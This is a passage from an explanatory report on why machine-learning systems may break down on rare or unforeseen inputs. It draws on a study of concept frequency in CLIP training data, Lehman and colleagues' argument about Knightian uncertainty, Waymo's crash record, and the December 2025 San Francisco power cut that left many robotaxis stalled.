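| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 8 million |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 4 million |

With a = 1.25, getting from 2% to 0.25% takes three halvings, or about 33 billion scenes. The number of types seen only once also keeps growing. At 32 million scenes, it would be 1% of that total, or 320,000.

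These figures depend on how the company sorts scenes into types. Practically every new scene belongs to an unseen type if two scenes must match in every pixel to count as the same type, but no new scene does if the only types are "brake" and "don't brake". A sensible scheme would group scenes that call for the same response, but this requires knowing in advance which differences matter. The estimate also assumes that new scenes are independent draws from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a move to another city. If the number of types is finite, the unseen share eventually falls faster than the formula predicts.

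### Rare concepts in collections of pictures

A network may learn little about a type that occurs only once in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how performance depends on a type's frequency. A "zero-shot" model handles a class or task without training examples made for it, as when CLIP classifies pictures given only the names of the classes. Udandarao and colleagues suspected that CLIP had already seen plenty of examples of those classes among its captioned pictures.

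"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections occurred in five training sets, the largest with 400 million pictures. A picture counted towards a concept only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging network also found it in the picture. The paper then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its frequency was multiplied by the same factor. If ten times as many pictures of a concept added 5 points of accuracy, for example, adding 20 points would take 10,000 times as many.

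The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million, so near-copies do not explain it. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the training sets. The same concepts also tended to be rare in different training sets, with concept frequencies correlating at 0.63 to 0.97 between sets. Collecting more of the web therefore mostly adds pictures of things that are already common.

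Udandarao and colleagues also gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these than on ImageNet. Rarity may not be the only reason, because some rare concepts, such as one of many species of tropical bird, would be hard to recognise however common they were in the training data. The gap narrowed among the larger models as accuracy rose, with each extra point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts.

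The results for image generators are less convincing because the main analysis scored how attractive the pictures were, which is a poor measure of whether they showed the right thing. Other measures gave similar trends, however. Overall, the study supports a gradual version of the critics' argument, in which models do worse on rarer things but improve as they get larger.

### Events that no distribution contained

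So far this report has assumed that the world doesn't change and that the training sample is too small. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this leaves out an important part of the problem, because people keep inventing products, fashions and ways of behaving that no earlier data could contain.

The argument uses a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. Risk is measurable uncertainty, as with dice. Knightian uncertainty concerns events that nobody can assign a probability to, often because nobody has thought of them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King give the example of the wheel. Before it existed, nobody could have stated the probability of its invention, because describing the event would have meant inventing the wheel.

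Some economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a neural network will also output a probability for any input, but there is no reason to expect that probability to be sensible when the input is far from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate suggests a position in between. If the future resembles the past, it gives the total probability of encountering something not seen before without identifying what that will be, but it can't be used to decide how to respond.

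The right response to something new may differ from what the known examples suggest. In one of their illustrations, an agent has learned to judge whether a mushroom is safe to eat from the size and thickness of its cap, and then finds an unfamiliar species with features that edible mushrooms share. Generalising from the examples means eating it, but a sensible forager leaves it alone because a mistake could be fatal. The new mushroom may lie well inside the convex hull of the known ones, so the danger doesn't depend on geometric extrapolation.

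### What the usual mathematics assumes

Lehman and colleagues blame the way researchers state the problem. Supervised learning, which fits a network to inputs paired with desired outputs, usually assumes that future inputs come from the training distribution. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent will act in the same environment it trained in. Its standard goal is to maximise the average of

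G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after, and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid a distant catastrophe. Training also usually consists of separate episodes. If every episode starts with a fresh robot, wearing out the motors to finish slightly faster costs nothing.

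Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues argue that somebody still has to anticipate what will change. Meta-learning, for instance, trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. The researcher still chooses the distribution of tasks, and an agent can do well by working out which familiar task it faces. Other methods protect an agent against disturbances such as sensor noise, but the researcher chooses the kind of disturbance.

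Training that ignores surprises can also make a system more fragile. For example, an aeroplane carrying only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly more efficient on normal days but much worse off when something unexpected happens.

A company that releases many copies of one system also risks having them all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 10,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, one of them stalls about every ten days. If they all stall in the same rare conditions, which occur on one day in 10,000, the average number of stalls per day is the same, but all 1,000 cars stall at once. A test that runs one car at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

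Cars that share one network also share the effects of chance in its training. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 networks with different random starting weights learned a noisy curve between 20 and 40. All of them fitted that range well, but between 0 and 50 their errors ran from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. If a fleet ran copies of the worst network, every car would have the same large error.

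These criticisms show that standard training doesn't directly reward an agent for coping with the unforeseen, but the agent may still learn to, since an ability can develop as a by-product of training for something else. Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad training data seem to cover much of what people do with language. They also cited the ARC puzzles as tasks that had exposed this weakness, but large gains on them since then make that example less persuasive.

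### How evolution copes

Lehman and colleagues contrast machine learning with biological evolution, which has no model of the future. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks. They spread rapidly and clogged water pipes, although their ancestors had never lived in those lakes.

They argue that four conditions make this kind of robustness possible. Over very long periods, lineages that can't cope with change die out. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on the future. New adaptations in one species create unforeseen problems for others. Finally, evolution can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. They call this strategy "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with the usual "anticipate-and-train", in which researchers collect the situations they expect, train one system on them and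 release it.

The comparison makes evolution look better than it is, because we notice the species that survive a move to a new continent and seldom hear about those that die out. Lehman and colleagues' own example, the trilobites, lasted more than 200 million years and then went extinct, which shows how much selection destroys. Life as a whole copes well with the unexpected, but selection eliminates most individuals in the process. A car company can't eliminate its worse designs by letting them fail in traffic, though it could try something similar in simulation. Lehman and colleagues don't claim that existing evolutionary algorithms solve the problem, since most of them search for the best solution to a fixed task and quickly lose their variety.

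### Driverless cars on ordinary days

City traffic is a good test of the critics' conclusion because it is varied and constantly changing, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their crash record. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows the number of crashes per million miles that involved any reported injury.

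| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The overall reduction is 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death it is 95%, or about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58.

These are Waymo's own figures, and the comparison depends on its assumptions. The company raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusted the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and left out motorways.

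An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal crash reports for driverless vehicles with police records for human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, the study found that Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Austin was an exception. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the institute's president describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale", and the institute calls for better federal monitoring.

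This record is strong evidence against the idea that systems built on neural networks must break down in an open-ended setting. Over so many miles, the cars must have met many scenes unlike any in their training data. But a Waymo car relies on more than a trained network. The cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), they can ask remote staff for help, and the company can suspend the service. Because the record comes from such a carefully restricted system, we can't tell from it how the networks would do alone.

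The record also can't rule out very rare dangers. A hazard that occurs on average once in 300 million miles has about a 40% chance of not having occurred yet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

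Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Staff who can answer 100 requests a minute can keep up with 95 a minute almost indefinitely. At 120 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after an hour 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front.

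The city's transport authority, SFCTA, describes the effects and a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. It says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The figure may be the number of stoppages rather than of separate cars, because Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

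At the hearing, Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for help, which had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. It declined to say how many remote staff it has per car. City officials said Waymo relied too much on police and firefighters to move its vehicles, and it agreed.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could be frozen after an earthquake or flood. Some of the cars were blocking one another. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that this is hard to fix if the system treats each car as independent, because staff may need to move particular cars first.

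The episode is ambiguous evidence about neural networks. The designers had anticipated the situation at each intersection, and the cars usually handled it, so the episode doesn't show a network extrapolating badly. But the designers had not prepared for thousands of such intersections at once. This is much closer to Lehman and colleagues' warning, published eleven months earlier, that many copies of one system could fail together in the same rare conditions. The failure also came from the whole service, including its staff and procedures, so replacing the networks with a better kind of learner might not have prevented it.

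### If the network generalises

The simplest reply to the critics is that an unseen type of input causes no trouble if the network handles it correctly. This contradicts the second premise, that the network's inductive bias is seldom correct outside the training data. If 2% of scenes are of unseen types and the network gets 99% of those right, unseen types cause errors in only 0.02% of all scenes, or one in 5,000.

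Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. It would be excellent for a machine that sorts bolts but terrible for a car if each error caused a crash. The reply also works better for rare events than for new ones like the unfamiliar mushroom, where features that used to indicate safety may no longer do so.

### If the system makes or collects new data

Another reply is that the training set can be enlarged. Kutz and colleagues describe the usual approach as collecting enough data to turn a problem into interpolation. They point out that this is difficult in much of science, where data are often limited. They also note that people planned a moon landing by extrapolating from the laws of gravitation, without examples of earlier landings.

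A system can also generate its own examples, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. This worked because the rules of a board game determine the result of every move exactly, so the program could practise under the same rules it would later be tested under.

A driving simulator only approximates the road. It can produce a thousand variations on each of the 20,000 scenes that occurred once, or put a fallen tree next to an unlit traffic light, and this should help a network generalise. It can't realistically include a new kind of vehicle whose behaviour nobody has observed or imagined. Lehman and colleagues suggest asking language models to invent rare but realistic situations, which would help designers anticipate more. They also describe POET, an algorithm that keeps generating new problems for itself to solve. They think such methods have made agents more adaptable, but mostly within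 a fixed class of environments. The fourth premise therefore has little force in board games, but much more wherever the simulator may omit something important.

### If it keeps learning

The critics' conclusion also assumes that nobody updates the system in time. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet regional outage information so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. A fleet has an advantage over human drivers because one car's mistake can lead to a correction in all of them.

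It is harder for a network to keep learning without engineers. A single rare event has little effect in gradient descent, as with the upside-down bodies in an image generator's training data, whereas a child who touches a hot stove once rarely does it again. Training on new examples can also damage what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and colleagues observe that work on continual learning has focused more on this problem than on coping with novelty.

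Even perfect learning after each mistake would not prevent the first one. In the earlier calculation with a = 1.25, the number of types a fleet has met grows as N^0.8, so a fleet that drives 32 times as far meets about 16 times as many types. Each new type is another chance of a first failure. The critics' argument therefore remains strong where a first failure can do irreversible harm.

### If it can check its answer or ask for help

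Testing several proposed answers can make up for a poor inductive bias, as it may have done on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but it is harder in traffic, where a car can't undo a turn. The car can instead predict the results of several manoeuvres before choosing one, but if a network makes the predictions, they may also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

One reply is that even if all four premises are true, the system can avoid a breakdown by handing control to a person. For this to work, the system has to recognise that it needs help, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs are unreliable. There must also be enough people to help and a working connection to them. The San Francisco power cut strained both at once.

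A system that gets no answer can stop. Lehman and colleagues count failing gracefully as a form of robustness, and stopping is often a graceful failure for one car on a quiet street, but it creates a new danger when hundreds of cars stop at busy intersections during an emergency.

### If people fail too

People also cope badly with some novel situations, so critics may be holding machines to a standard that nobody meets. This reply disputes what counts as breaking down, not the premises. Human drivers also had trouble in the power cut. The police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

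Waymo's low crash rate, however, doesn't show that its cars handle novelty better than people do. Human drivers crash on familiar roads because they are drunk, tired or distracted, and a machine can avoid those crashes without being any good at the unexpected. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes than a person on 99.9% of its miles, and ten times as many on the remaining 0.1%, where something strange is happening. Its overall rate is then

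0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21

of the human rate, which is still 79% lower. Such a car would save many lives. But the strange miles would account for about 5% of its crashes, and if they came on the same day for the whole fleet, those crashes would happen together.
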